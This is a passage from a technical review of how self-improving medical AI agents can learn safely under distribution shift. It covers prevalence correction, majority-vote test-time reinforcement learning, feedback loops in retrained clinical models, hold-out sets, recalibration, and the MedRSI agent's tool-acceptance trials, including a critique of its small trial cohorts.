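In a pure prevalence shift, the disease looks the same in those who have it, so the part in brackets stays the same. Dividing the new odds by the old ones therefore leaves only the prevalence terms:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

When prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the odds fall from 1/4 to 1/19, so each patient's odds are multiplied by 4/19, or about 0.21. A patient with a 50% risk goes from odds of 1 to odds of 0.21, which is a risk of about 17%. A 90% risk becomes about 65%.

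An agent can estimate the new prevalence from its own alerts, if its sensitivity and specificity have not changed. With both at 90%, it flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others:

alert rate = 0.9 × prevalence + 0.1 × (1 − prevalence) = 0.1 + 0.8 × prevalence

At 20% prevalence, 26% of patients trigger an alert. If the alert rate falls to 14%, the equation gives a prevalence of 5%. This correction works very well when only prevalence has changed. It uses no diagnoses, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and can be undone with one line of code.

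### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the cause

The hospital would also see a 14% alert rate if prevalence were still 20% but the agent's sensitivity had fallen to 30%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before | Prevalence falls to 5% | Sensitivity falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 45 | 60 |
| False alerts | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| All alerts | 260 | 140 | 140 |
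| Patients with the disease but no alert | 20 | 5 | 140 |

Looking at the images themselves may not help. Suppose a new scanner blurs small tumours, so that three in four patients with the disease now have images just like those of healthy people. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease, but only 50 look as if they do and 950 look healthy. If prevalence had fallen to 5%, 50 patients would also look diseased and 950 healthy. The two sets of images have the same distribution, so no test that uses only images can tell them apart, even with a million patients. (The agent flags 45 of the 50 visible cases and, by chance, 15 of the 150 hidden ones, which is how its sensitivity comes to be 30%.)

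Other scanner faults are easier to detect. If the new scanner gave tumours an appearance that the old one never produced, the method from Roschewitz and colleagues could find a difference that prevalence does not explain. Unlabelled data can therefore sometimes rule out a pure prevalence shift but can't establish one.

If sensitivity has fallen sharply, applying the prevalence correction makes the agent miss even more patients with the disease. Suppose the agent alerts staff when a patient's risk reaches 50%. After the correction, a patient needs an uncorrected risk of about 83% to trigger an alert. If a third of the 60 patients the agent still detected had uncorrected risks between 50% and 83%, it now misses those 20 as well, and its sensitivity falls from 30% to 20%. The alert rate also falls again, so an agent that kept estimating prevalence from its corrected alerts would lower its estimate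 further.

A few confirmed diagnoses would show whether prevalence fell or sensitivity collapsed. Among the 860 patients without an alert, 0.6% have the disease if prevalence fell, and 16% have it if sensitivity collapsed. The hospital could obtain independent diagnoses for 50 of these patients, chosen at random. It would most likely find no cases if prevalence fell, and about eight if sensitivity collapsed. Measuring sensitivity precisely would take many more patients.

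### Rewarding the majority answer

An agent's language model can also train on cases without a diagnosis by treating its own most common answer as correct, a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times. Each answer that matched the most common one received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The model then trained on 32 of the answers with GRPO, which makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. One mathematics model's score on AIME 2024, a hard math competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

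Voting helps if the model tends to be right about the question. If there are two possible answers and each vote has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 15 independent votes is right about 79% of the time. If each vote has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 21% of the time. With 63 votes, the figures are about 95% and 5%, so extra votes only make the model's most common answer more likely to win.

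Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung, and the agent answers "pneumonia" 40 times and "clot" 24 times. Answers that match the majority earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.625. Each "pneumonia" therefore scores 0.375 above average and each "clot" 0.625 below. Training makes "pneumonia" more likely, so the next vote will be more lopsided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes each round.

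In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mathematically separate two sources of error in majority votes. Chance error from taking few votes shrinks rapidly as votes are added, but error from the model's own preference for a wrong answer does not shrink at all. They conclude that a wrong preference is "generally unidentifiable without external supervision", because a model's answers can agree just as strongly when they are wrong. The falling alert rate presents a similar problem, since in both cases two different states of the world produce the same unlabelled data.

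When Wang and colleagues applied TTRL to mathematics questions from the exam set MMLU-Pro, one model's accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, while a smaller model's fell from 40% to 11%. Their method, which learns more cautiously when the vote is close, matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong. Both ideas protect against a narrow majority, but neither can detect when most answers agree on the wrong diagnosis.

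*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested TTRL on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. The average accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. The accuracy of its majority answer did not improve, however, and its answers became much less varied, so training had mostly made the model give its majority answer more often.

Fan and colleagues blame the multiple-choice format. They gave a model the same mathematics problems with free-form answers and with four options. TTRL steadily improved accuracy on the free-form version, but with four options accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Wrong free-form answers tend to scatter over many numbers, so few of them match the majority and earn a reward, even when the majority is wrong. With only four options, many wrong attempts land on the same letter, and all of them are rewarded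 when that letter is the majority answer.

Free-text diagnoses are not necessarily safe either. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) tested the same kind of training on image recognition without answer options. One model became less accurate than its unadapted version in five of six tests, and another did in all six. In one test, the share of questions for which at least one of 32 attempts was correct dropped from 61.5% to 36.6%, and voting cannot recover a right answer that no attempt produced. Free-text answers protect a model only when its wrong answers vary, and wrong diagnoses often don't, since many different illnesses can be mistaken for pneumonia.

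The most successful remedies bring in outside information. Fan and colleagues replaced the vote with a second model that scores each step of the medical reasoning and used the lowest score as the reward. Average accuracy rose to 74.0%. When they used the average score instead, the reward went up while accuracy went down. *Beyond Majority Vote* trains a judge on labelled examples from before the shift, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with an external tool. These methods need no diagnoses for the new patients, but they are only as current as the judge or tool, so a judge trained on an outdated guideline will reward outdated diagnoses.

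These gains also come from exam questions, and the models trained on the same questions they were later tested on. Fan and colleagues found that their method also helped on other question sets, which is encouraging, but doctors seeing real patients are not given four options that include the correct answer.

### How self-training erases rare diseases

An agent that learns from its own answers can improve on average while getting worse at diagnosing a rare disease. For example, an agent choosing between two diagnoses might be right for 60% of patients with a common disease and 30% of those with a rare one. With a majority vote over 15 answers per patient, those figures become 79% and 5%. If one patient in 100 has the rare disease, overall accuracy rises from about 60% to 78%, which hides the decline for patients with the rare disease.

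If the agent then trained until it matched its majority answers, it would recognise the rare disease in 5% of the patients who have it. A second round of voting would reduce that to almost zero. The agent would also stop suggesting the tests that could prove it wrong, so the missed cases might never be found.

The closest medical result to this is the collapse at hospital 5, where the network stopped answering "tumour" although half of the images contained tumour. The experiment did not include a rare disease, but one that starts with far fewer correct answers seems likely to be at greater risk of disappearing from the network's answers.

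An agent can also lose knowledge of rare diseases from its memory. When EvoClinician's instructions are full, it first removes the rules that its grader has cited least in recent cases. These would include a rule about a disease seen in one in 500 patients, even if it is the most valuable rule the agent has. A hospital can prevent this by exempting rules about rare, dangerous diseases from automatic removal. If the agent learns by changing its weights, the hospital can keep a set of confirmed rare cases and reject any update that makes the agent worse at recognising them.

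### Lessons that the agent grades itself

An agent can also learn without confirmed diagnoses by writing graded notes. EvoClinician uses a similar method, but its judge sees the true diagnosis. In a clinic, the grader would often have to assess the reasoning without knowing whether the diagnosis was right.

Suppose the agent diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and the grader approves 90% of the right diagnoses and 60% of the wrong ones, because a wrong diagnosis can be well argued. If the agent stores a lesson from each approved diagnosis, 72 lessons come from right diagnoses and 12 from wrong ones, so one lesson in seven comes from an error. In a group of 100 patients whom the agent diagnoses correctly only 40% of the time, the same grader would approve 36 right diagnoses and 36 wrong ones. Half of the lessons about these patients, who most need better care, would then come from errors.

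Notes are safer when the agent can check them itself, such as a note that a certain tool crashes on very large images or that a clinic files its old scans under a different name. If such a note is wrong, the agent will find out the next time it relies on it. But relying on a note that a certain shadow is harmless won't reveal whether the note is wrong, so the agent can save the case but should not use it until pathology or a specialist confirms the diagnosis.

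### Memories that outlive their scanner or protocol

Even a correct lesson can go out of date. The rule about haze on low-dose CT scans, for example, may hold only until the hospital replaces the scanner. EvoClinician's memory would not help staff find such an outdated rule, because the entries He and colleagues describe record the patient's situation, the agent's action, the result and the grade, but not the date or equipment.

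Adding a date to each lesson is easy and lets staff find everything the agent learned before a known change. But staff can't tell from the date alone which lessons the change affected. For example, a new CT scanner doesn't affect a lesson about interpreting a blood count.

Deleting every note after a fixed time is a crude solution. Suppose notes expire after six months, and the agent wrote the rule about haze just before the hospital replaced the scanner. In a department that performs 20 low-dose scans a week, the agent would read about 520 scans before the outdated rule expired. It would also lose good lessons. If the hospital sees a certain disease twice a year on average, a six-month memory would hold no case of it about 37% of the time.

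Labels that record where each lesson came from are more useful. A lesson from an image could carry the scanner, its software version and the imaging protocol, and a lesson about a diagnosis could carry the edition of the guideline it was based on. When the hospital replaces the scanner, it can suspend every lesson that depends on the old one and keep the rest. Staff can restore a suspended lesson after checking it on images from the new scanner. The same approach would stop a dozen old notes about a blood pressure of 135 from crowding out the one with the new threshold.

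Labels have limits, though. Someone has to notice and record each change, and a supplier may update a scanner's software without telling the department that runs the agent. If the agent combines ten notes into a general rule, the rule must carry the labels of all ten, or it will stay in use when those notes are suspended. Strict matching also gives the agent less experience to draw on, and a hospital with five identical scanners may gain nothing by keeping a separate memory for each. The case for labels rests on reasoning rather than measurements, so a hospital that adopts them should test how much they help.

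A sensible design would combine these remedies by labeling every lesson, suspending lessons when something they depend on changes, and using expiry dates only to prompt a review. It might review lessons about equipment every six months and lessons about anatomy only every few years.

The table applies the same caution to each kind of shift. It assumes staff have already looked for the shift's cause, because an agent that misidentifies the shift will learn the wrong thing.

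| What has changed | What the agent can safely learn without confirmed diagnoses | What still needs outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner or tissue stain | The brightness, contrast and noise of the new images, from a large batch with the usual mix of patients | Whether it still detects the disease as well as before |
| Mix of patients (covariate shift) | Which groups now arrive, and how often | Its accuracy in groups it has seldom seen |
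| Prevalence | Corrected risk estimates, once staff have shown that sensitivity and specificity have not changed | The proof that only prevalence changed |
| Laboratory test or record form | The new layout of the data | The conversion factor or the new meaning of a field, from the laboratory or the records department |
| Definition or treatment of the disease (concept shift) | Nothing about the diagnosis | The new guideline, and cases diagnosed under it |
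| Several things at once, or an unknown cause | Nothing lasting; it can save the cases for later | The cause, from equipment logs and a random sample of confirmed diagnoses |

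## Learning from outcomes the agent has influenced

An agent that can't rely on its own answers could instead learn from what happens to its patients. But once doctors act on the agent's advice, the outcomes depend partly on that advice. If a correct sepsis warning leads to early antibiotics that keep the patient from deteriorating, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

Suppose an agent monitors 1,000 ward patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without its warnings. It flags 80 of those 100, along with 120 patients who would not have deteriorated. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the 80.

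| Per 1,000 patients | If nobody acted on the warnings | In the actual record |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 120 | 160 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

An agent that learns from this record treats the 40 saved patients as errors and lowers the risk it assigns to similar patients from 40% to 20%. If doctors act only on risks above 30%, they will stop treating these patients, and 40 more in every 1,000 will deteriorate. The next record will show a 40% risk, and the agent will start warning again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that change the outcomes they predict, lists such oscillation among the risks of repeated retraining. An agent that learns through its memory could make the same mistake by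 storing a note that patients like these usually recover.

The 20% figure is correct for patients whose doctors receive a warning and act on it. But a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, and the record no longer contains that for flagged patients.

### Repeated retraining in simulated intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated this problem with the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives the details. The researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. For a set share of the model's correct warnings, they changed the outcome from death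 to survival, as if the warning had saved the patient. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process, each time setting the warning threshold to detect 90% of deaths.

When 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, a single retraining lowered specificity from 44% to 27%. Out of 1,000 survivors, the model would wrongly flag 730 instead of 560. (The published summary calls this a 39% loss because it measures the drop relative to the starting value.)

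A second scenario tested whether one model's success could spoil the training data for another. In the New York training records, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed an acute kidney injury. A model that helps doctors prevent kidney injuries also prevents some of these deaths, which changes the data for any model later trained to predict death. In a third scenario, two models ran at once. When doctors acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other's prediction no longer applied.

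| Scenario | Measure | No influence | Low influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, retrained repeatedly | Average specificity | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| New model trained after another was in use | Specificity | 63% | 58% | 54% |
| Two models at once | Valid, correct predictions of death | 49% | 49% | 35% |
| Two models at once | Valid, correct predictions of kidney injury | 45% | 44% | 33% |

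In the top two rows, low influence means that 5% of correct warnings prevented the outcome, and high influence means that 50% did. For the two models in use at once, low influence means that doctors acted on 10% of predictions, and high influence means that they acted on 75%.

The first drop in specificity is surprisingly large, given how few outcomes the simulation changed. This may be partly because the simulation also assumes that doctors neglect 1% of the patients the model correctly clears, and that these patients die. If one patient in ten dies, four or five patients in every 1,000 would be saved and about four neglected. The neglected patients looked healthy, so a model that must detect 90% of deaths has to lower its threshold a long way to make up for them. Raising the share of life-saving warnings from 5% to 50% lowered average specificity by only seven more points, which fits this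 explanation. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining does harm even with little or no neglect, but successful warnings alone may not explain the 39% loss.

The result for two models follows largely from the assumption that any action invalidates the other model's prediction. It is still a useful warning for an agent that gives several pieces of advice about one patient. Vaid and colleagues recommend reissuing all predictions after each change in treatment.

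### False alarms that come true

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that helps doctors decide whom to offer ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. Doctors don't offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, and the model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Such patients die without ECMO, and after retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for them. If ECMO improves, the hospital will have no data on whether such patients would now survive with it, because none of them receive it.

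Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using 31,269 records from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. The model initially predicted death for one in five survivors, a false positive rate of 20%. When the simulated doctor trusted one of these wrong predictions, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death, as if the patient had received palliative care instead of treatment.

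With full trust, the false positive rate kept rising as the model was updated on these records. In one test, AUROC stayed stable because the updates raised patients' predicted risks without changing their ranking much, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

A model updated every year did better than one that never changed when this feedback was absent, but worse when it was present. Retraining on only the past year's data was one of the worst methods, while retraining on all the data since the start was one of the best. The Toronto model did best when retrained on the last 60 days, but no doctor saw its predictions, so they could not influence the outcomes in its training data. An agent in live use may need to keep more old data than the Toronto result suggests.

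A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined ways to slow the decline. The threshold with the best initial score had a false positive rate of 19%, but a stricter one, with a rate of 9%, gave better results in the long run. When the false positive rate was high, small networks deteriorated less than large ones, which can memorize more of the wrong labels. Methods for finding individual contaminated labels did poorly. A silent trial can't reveal the problem, because doctors don't see the predictions and so can't act on them.

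Both papers focus on the worst case, in which doctors trust the model completely. With a 10% death rate and a 20% false positive rate, this would turn 180 survivors in every 1,000 patients into deaths. It is hard to imagine an intensive care unit trusting a model that much. In the 2020 simulations, false alarms rose considerably more slowly when doctors trusted the model less.

### A warning system in live use

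Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, a system that warns staff when a ward patient may deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts before deciding whether to retrain the system. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The team then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. The simulation they considered most representative of CHARTwatch gave each alert a 10% chance of saving the patient.

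Each retraining changed AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. This suggests the effect is fairly mild for a system that prevents few outcomes. The work is a research poster, and it isn't an independent replication because two of its authors also worked on the earlier simulations. AUROC is also a weak measure here, because an agent that halved every patient's risk, as in the opening example, would have exactly the same AUROC as before.

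### Patients whom nobody tested

Vaid and colleagues consider diagnostic models immune to this kind of error because treatment can't change what disease a patient already had. But doctors don't test everyone for a disease, and the agent's advice may affect whom they test.

Suppose 400 patients have a faint lung nodule of a kind that is cancerous in 10% of cases, so 40 of them have cancer. The agent classifies these nodules as harmless, and doctors biopsy only 20 patients who worry them for other reasons. Eight of the 20 have cancer. The agent estimates the risk at 2% (8 in 400) if it counts the untested patients as healthy, or 40% (8 in 20) if it leaves them out. If the 2% estimate leads it to advise against biopsies more firmly, next year's record will contain even fewer confirmed cancers.

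As with measuring sensitivity, checking a random sample of the untested patients can correct the problem. A sample of 50 of the 380 would include about four with cancer, which suggests about 30 in the whole untested group. Adding the eight known cases gives 38, close to the true 40, though an estimate from a sample this small could easily be off by half. Few patients would agree to a biopsy for this purpose, but a repeat scan a few months later might be acceptable.

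If the record contains the doctors' reasons for ordering biopsies, statisticians can instead give extra weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. This places no extra burden on patients, but it fails for any group that doctors never test.

### Answers copied into the record

The diagnosis in the record may also come from the agent itself. Suppose the agent is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. Doctors accept its answer unchecked for half of the patients and correctly diagnose the other half themselves. About 50 of its 100 errors then enter the record as the diagnosis, so its accuracy measured against the record is 95%. If doctors later check only one patient in five, its measured accuracy rises to 98%, even though the agent has not improved.

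An agent that trains on a record of outcomes it has influenced learns to repeat its own mistakes. VIBEMed's rule for counting successes has a similar weakness because it depends on how many recommendations clinicians adopt. An agent that drafts reports also has this weakness if a doctor signs a draft with a wrong sentence and the agent later retrieves it as evidence.

A copied answer therefore doesn't confirm a diagnosis, and neither does asking the doctor afterwards, because the doctor has already seen the agent's answer. Adam and colleagues suggest recording the doctor's opinion just before and just after the prediction for a random fraction of patients. Comparing the two opinions would also show how often the agent changes doctors' minds. At five minutes per patient, recording both opinions for 50 patients would take about four hours.

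### Recording, reviewing and adjusting

Hospitals could record each piece of advice the agent gives, who saw it and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend this, though they note that hospitals may have to stop using their models until they have built a system for it. Even complete records can't show what a doctor would have done without the advice.

It is also unclear how an agent should use the log. When Vaid and colleagues gave their model an extra input showing who had been treated because of a prediction, it relied too heavily on that input and did worse on later patients. An agent could instead leave out every patient the model flagged, which worked best in the 2020 simulations of false alarms that come true. In the opening example, however, the only deteriorations left would be the 20 that the agent missed, so it could no longer learn from the cases it recognises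 best.

Colacci and colleagues left out only the flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and found that this may help. In the opening example, this would leave 40 flagged patients, all of whom deteriorated, so the agent could learn that their risk is 100% instead of 40%. The agent might still rank patients correctly by risk, but its risk estimates would be wrong.

Independent review of a random sample works well against copied answers, and also against selective testing if the sample includes untested patients. The main resource it requires is specialists' time. But no reviewer can tell whether a particular treated patient would have deteriorated without treatment.

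Causal adjustment estimates a group's risk without treatment by comparing treated patients with untreated ones who were similar in other ways. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) points out that looking only at flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat isn't enough. Doctors may have left them untreated because they looked well, so their outcomes would make the warnings seem needless. Adjustment can correct for this only if the record contains what the doctors noticed. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore prefer data from randomized trials.

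### Randomly withholding advice

The most reliable way to learn what patients' risk would be without the agent's advice is to withhold the advice for some patients chosen at random. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) calls these patients a hold-out set. Their doctors don't see the risk score but can still offer every treatment, and developers retrain the model only on these patients.

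Withholding warnings to collect data can harm many patients. In the opening example, the agent's warnings prevent 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. If the hospital wanted to learn from 70 deteriorations among patients without warnings, it would have to withhold warnings from about 700 patients. About 28 of them would deteriorate when a warning could have prevented it.

Chislett and colleagues argue that whether a hold-out set, in which some patients' scores are withheld, is acceptable depends on the harm it could cause, and they compare two models. SPARRA predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for people in Scotland. Family doctors have time to act and other information to go on, so any harm from withholding a score is probably small and slow. The Epic sepsis model is used for patients who are already in hospital and may need treatment within minutes. They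 consider a hold-out set for that model a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

They acknowledge that withholding a useful score doesn't meet the usual ethical standard for a randomized trial, which is genuine uncertainty about which group will do better. They argue that without a hold-out set the score becomes less accurate for everyone. This is a reasonable argument for SPARRA, but a hold-out set exposes some patients to a risk mainly for the benefit of others. Withholding a good score is also harder to justify when a wrong score can do more harm, which is when keeping the score accurate matters most.

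Asking for consent creates another problem, since volunteers are seldom typical patients. Chislett and colleagues think random selection without consent could be justified when the harm is neither serious nor immediate and the patients are not in a vulnerable state, though they add that it could damage public trust. Selecting whole hospitals or regions at random gives everyone in one place the same care, but care then differs from place to place, which is known as a "postcode lottery".

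A hospital group can avoid much of the difficulty by introducing a new agent to its sites in stages, in random order. Sites that are still waiting provide outcomes the agent hasn't influenced, and nobody loses advice they already had. But these data eventually go out of date, and the group can't repeat the process once every site uses the agent.

Better statistical methods can reduce the number of patients a trial needs. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used a Michigan trial that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive either phone calls meant to prevent readmission or no calls. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model predicted readmission better than its existing score. If it had used only the patients who received no calls, it would have needed a trial of more than 1,000 patients for an 80% chance of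 detecting the improvement.

Chen and colleagues reduced this to 200 by also using the patients who were called. They estimated each patient's risk without a call and the effect of calling, then reweighted the called patients to resemble a group that nobody had called. The method depends on both estimates being accurate, and it was tested for comparing models, not retraining them. It also needs some patients to go without the intervention, and withholding a phone call is easier to justify than withholding antibiotics.

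### Recalibrating or retraining

If a hospital has only a few outcomes that the agent hasn't influenced, it has to decide how much of the model to change. Full retraining can change everything the model has learned. Recalibration keeps the model and changes only how its scores translate into risks, often with just two numbers, a and b:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

Here *a* raises or lowers everyone's risk, and *b* spreads the risks out or pulls them together. Suppose the hospital has 500 suitable patients, 50 of whom deteriorated. Their average risk is 10%, plus or minus about 2.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to correct a model that predicts an average of 20%. But 500 patients are far too few to relearn how 91 inputs, as in the Toronto model, relate to the outcome.

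Recalibration can't improve how a model ranks patients as long as b is positive. If a new treatment helps only patients with diabetes, recalibration will lower everyone's predicted risk a little instead of lowering it a lot for patients with diabetes. Fixing this requires retraining the model, or at least adding a separate correction for patients with diabetes, with enough outcomes in that group to estimate the correction.

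Recalibration doesn't protect against contaminated outcomes either. In the opening example, it would cut the predicted risk for flagged patients from 40% to 20%, just as retraining would. Vaid and colleagues recalibrated their model after every retraining, and it still got worse. The advantage of recalibration is that it changes only two numbers, which staff can inspect and restore.

There is little direct evidence on whether retraining or recalibration works better. HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model* reports that a tool for predicting readmission or death after intensive care improved after both were done, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. When there are few labels, it is safer to recalibrate on outcomes the agent hasn't influenced, and to retrain only if the model has become worse at ranking patients and the hospital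 has enough such outcomes to correct it.

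## Testing a change before the agent keeps it

An acceptance test checks whether an agent does better with a change than without it. Any change, such as a recalibrated score, a new rule in memory or a new tool, must pass this test before it becomes part of the agent in use. Many self-improving agents have a very weak test. They keep any change that raises their score on a small set of cases, so they also keep changes that raised it only by chance.

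*MedRSI* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical agent with a stricter rule, which keeps a new tool only if it still helps in three further groups of patients. The rule worked well in the experiments, but the groups were so small that a single patient could decide the result.

### How failures become tools

MedRSI starts as a general-purpose software agent that runs GPT-4o and has no medical tools. It has to diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the retina and heart disease from three-dimensional ultrasound. The model and the basic workflow never change, and only the collection of tools grows.

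In each of 20 rounds, the agent diagnoses 120 glaucoma and 60 heart disease cases, and it sees the correct answers only after submitting its own. It then groups related errors, works out which ability it lacks and builds up to six candidate tools. It can do this by writing code, combining existing tools or training a new model.

In round 3, for instance, the agent made 27 glaucoma errors in which it described the optic cup, the hollow at the centre of the optic disc, as "moderately enlarged". The true ratio of cup to disc in these cases ranged from 0.42 to 0.81, and a high ratio suggests glaucoma. The agent concluded that it needed to measure the cup, so it trained a model to outline the cup and disc. In the next round, it built a second tool that calculates the ratio from the outlines.

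### Weighting errors by their consequences

The agent can't work on every error, so MedRSI ranks them by how much harm they could do. A second copy of GPT-4o acts as a judge. It considers how each wrong diagnosis would have changed the patient's care and scores the consequence from 0 (negligible) to 4 (critical). Dividing the score by 4 gives c, and the priority of the case is

q = e × (1 + λc)

Here e is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, and λ is the weight given to consequences. Wu and colleagues set λ to 2. If the agent calls an eye with advanced glaucoma normal and the patient goes home, the judge might give a score of 3, so c is 0.75 and q is 2.5. If it calls early glaucoma "suspect" and recommends a prompt recheck, the score might be 1, which makes q 1.5.

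When Wu and colleagues set λ to zero, so that every error counted the same, the agent spent 63% of its effort in the first ten rounds on borderline eyes, where a wrong answer mattered little. It reached 97.8% balanced accuracy on its training cases but only 88.7% on test cases. With weighting, it reached 95.7% and 94.1%, and it missed advanced glaucoma in 0.4% of test cases, down from 1.3%. The unweighted agent did slightly better on the borderline eyes.

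All of this depends on the judge. Wu and colleagues say clinicians checked its scores, but they don't report how often the clinicians agreed with it. The scores also depend on how advanced the disease is, and they don't explain where that information came from for the public glaucoma images. The same judge guides the agent and measures the harm from its remaining errors, so anything the judge consistently misses would affect both.

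### Three more cohorts before a tool becomes permanent

A candidate first has to raise balanced accuracy on a discovery cohort, and any gain is enough. MedRSI then freezes the tool and tries it on three further cohorts. In each one, it compares the current agent with a copy that has the new tool and may choose whether to use it. The tool becomes permanent only if it meets two conditions:

- Balanced accuracy rises by more than 0.5 percentage points on average across the three cohorts.
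- Clinical cost, the average of e × c over all patients, does not rise on average.

If the agent has gained another tool in the meantime, MedRSI repeats the comparison, because two tools that help separately may clash.

A tool could still pass the cost condition while causing a critical error that the old agent didn't make, because correcting four minor errors lowers the total cost by as much as one new critical error raises it.

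Over 20 rounds, the agent built 118 candidate tools for the two diseases. Of these, 41 passed the discovery test and 16 became permanent. Balanced accuracy on a locked test set rose from 56.2% to 94.1% for glaucoma and from 56.5% to 82.3% for heart disease. Wu and colleagues also ran the glaucoma task for 30 rounds with parts of the method switched off.

| Version | Balanced accuracy, round 20 | Balanced accuracy, round 30 | Clinical cost per 100 patients, round 20 |
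|---|---|---|---|
| Full MedRSI | 94.1% | 94.4% | 2.5 |
| One trial cohort instead of three | 90.6% | 84.7% | 4.7 |
| All errors weighted equally | 88.7% | 88.3% | 6.0 |
| Tools kept at once | 82.4% | 76.9% | 7.6 |
| Equal weights and tools kept at once | 77.4% | 72.7% | 9.2 |

After eight rounds, the version that kept new tools immediately scored 89.6% and full MedRSI scored 88.6%, so a short pilot would have favoured the wrong version. By round 30, that version had collected 57 tools, compared with 18 for full MedRSI, and its accuracy had been falling for a long time.

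### A tool that learned the camera

One candidate tool scored the texture of the rim of the optic nerve head. It raised balanced accuracy by 6.1 points on the discovery cohort, but accuracy fell by 2.3, 5.4 and 3.1 points on the next three cohorts. The tool had picked up features of the camera and lighting in the discovery cohort.

The version that kept new tools immediately used the texture tool in 81% of later glaucoma cases. The tool's misleading scores caused new errors, which the agent treated as signs that it lacked other abilities. Within four rounds, it had built three more tools to process the texture score. A bad tool can therefore cause wrong diagnoses and also change which failures the agent studies and what it builds next.

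Full MedRSI rejected the texture tool, but the reported average doesn't match the stated rule. The three trial changes average −3.6 points, while the paper reports −1.2, which is the average with the discovery gain included. The rule is supposed to exclude that gain. The tool fails either way, but if Wu and colleagues calculated every average like this, their trials were easier to pass than the paper states. A tool that gained 6 points at discovery and then lost 1 point in each trial would average +0.75 and become permanent.

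### Eight glaucoma cases per cohort

Wu and colleagues set aside 200 glaucoma images for the trials, about 67 for each of the three cohorts. In the test set, 11.5% of the images showed glaucoma. If the trial images were similar, each cohort held about eight glaucoma cases, and changing the answer on one of them would move that cohort's balanced accuracy by about six points. The average over the three cohorts would move by about two points, four times the gain a tool needed to pass.

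A tool could therefore pass by luck. If a tool changed the agent's answers for two glaucoma patients and six healthy people across the three cohorts, and each change was as likely to help as to hurt, it would meet the accuracy condition about 42% of the time. The heart disease trials were even smaller, with 19 people in all. Each cohort had about six people, perhaps two of whom had heart disease, so one changed answer could move balanced accuracy by 25 points.

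No patient appeared in two cohorts for the same tool, but different tools shared trial data, and 22 glaucoma tools were tested on the same 200 images. The agent could consult the results of rejected tools when designing new ones, so the trial images influenced later candidates.

The cohorts were portions of stored collections, not later periods of care, and every case came with a reference label. No trial had to wait for pathology results, and no guideline changed during a trial.

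The final results are more reliable because the researchers used the test set only after each run had finished. A gain of 38 points is far too large to be luck. Smaller differences are less certain because the test set had only 23 glaucoma cases. A single run should have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the paper's interval of 92.8% to 95.4% looks too narrow, even for an average of five runs. When Wu and colleagues reran MedAgent-Pro, an earlier agent with tools designed by people, MedRSI beat it by 4.5 points, which is equivalent to about two glaucoma patients.

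A separate experiment used private data from two eye centres and had larger trials. Each cohort had 130 eyes, about 49 with glaucoma, so one changed answer moved balanced accuracy by only about a point. A tool that combined three kinds of eye examination raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points at discovery and by 5.1, 6.8 and 5.6 points in the three trials, gains that are unlikely to be due to chance.

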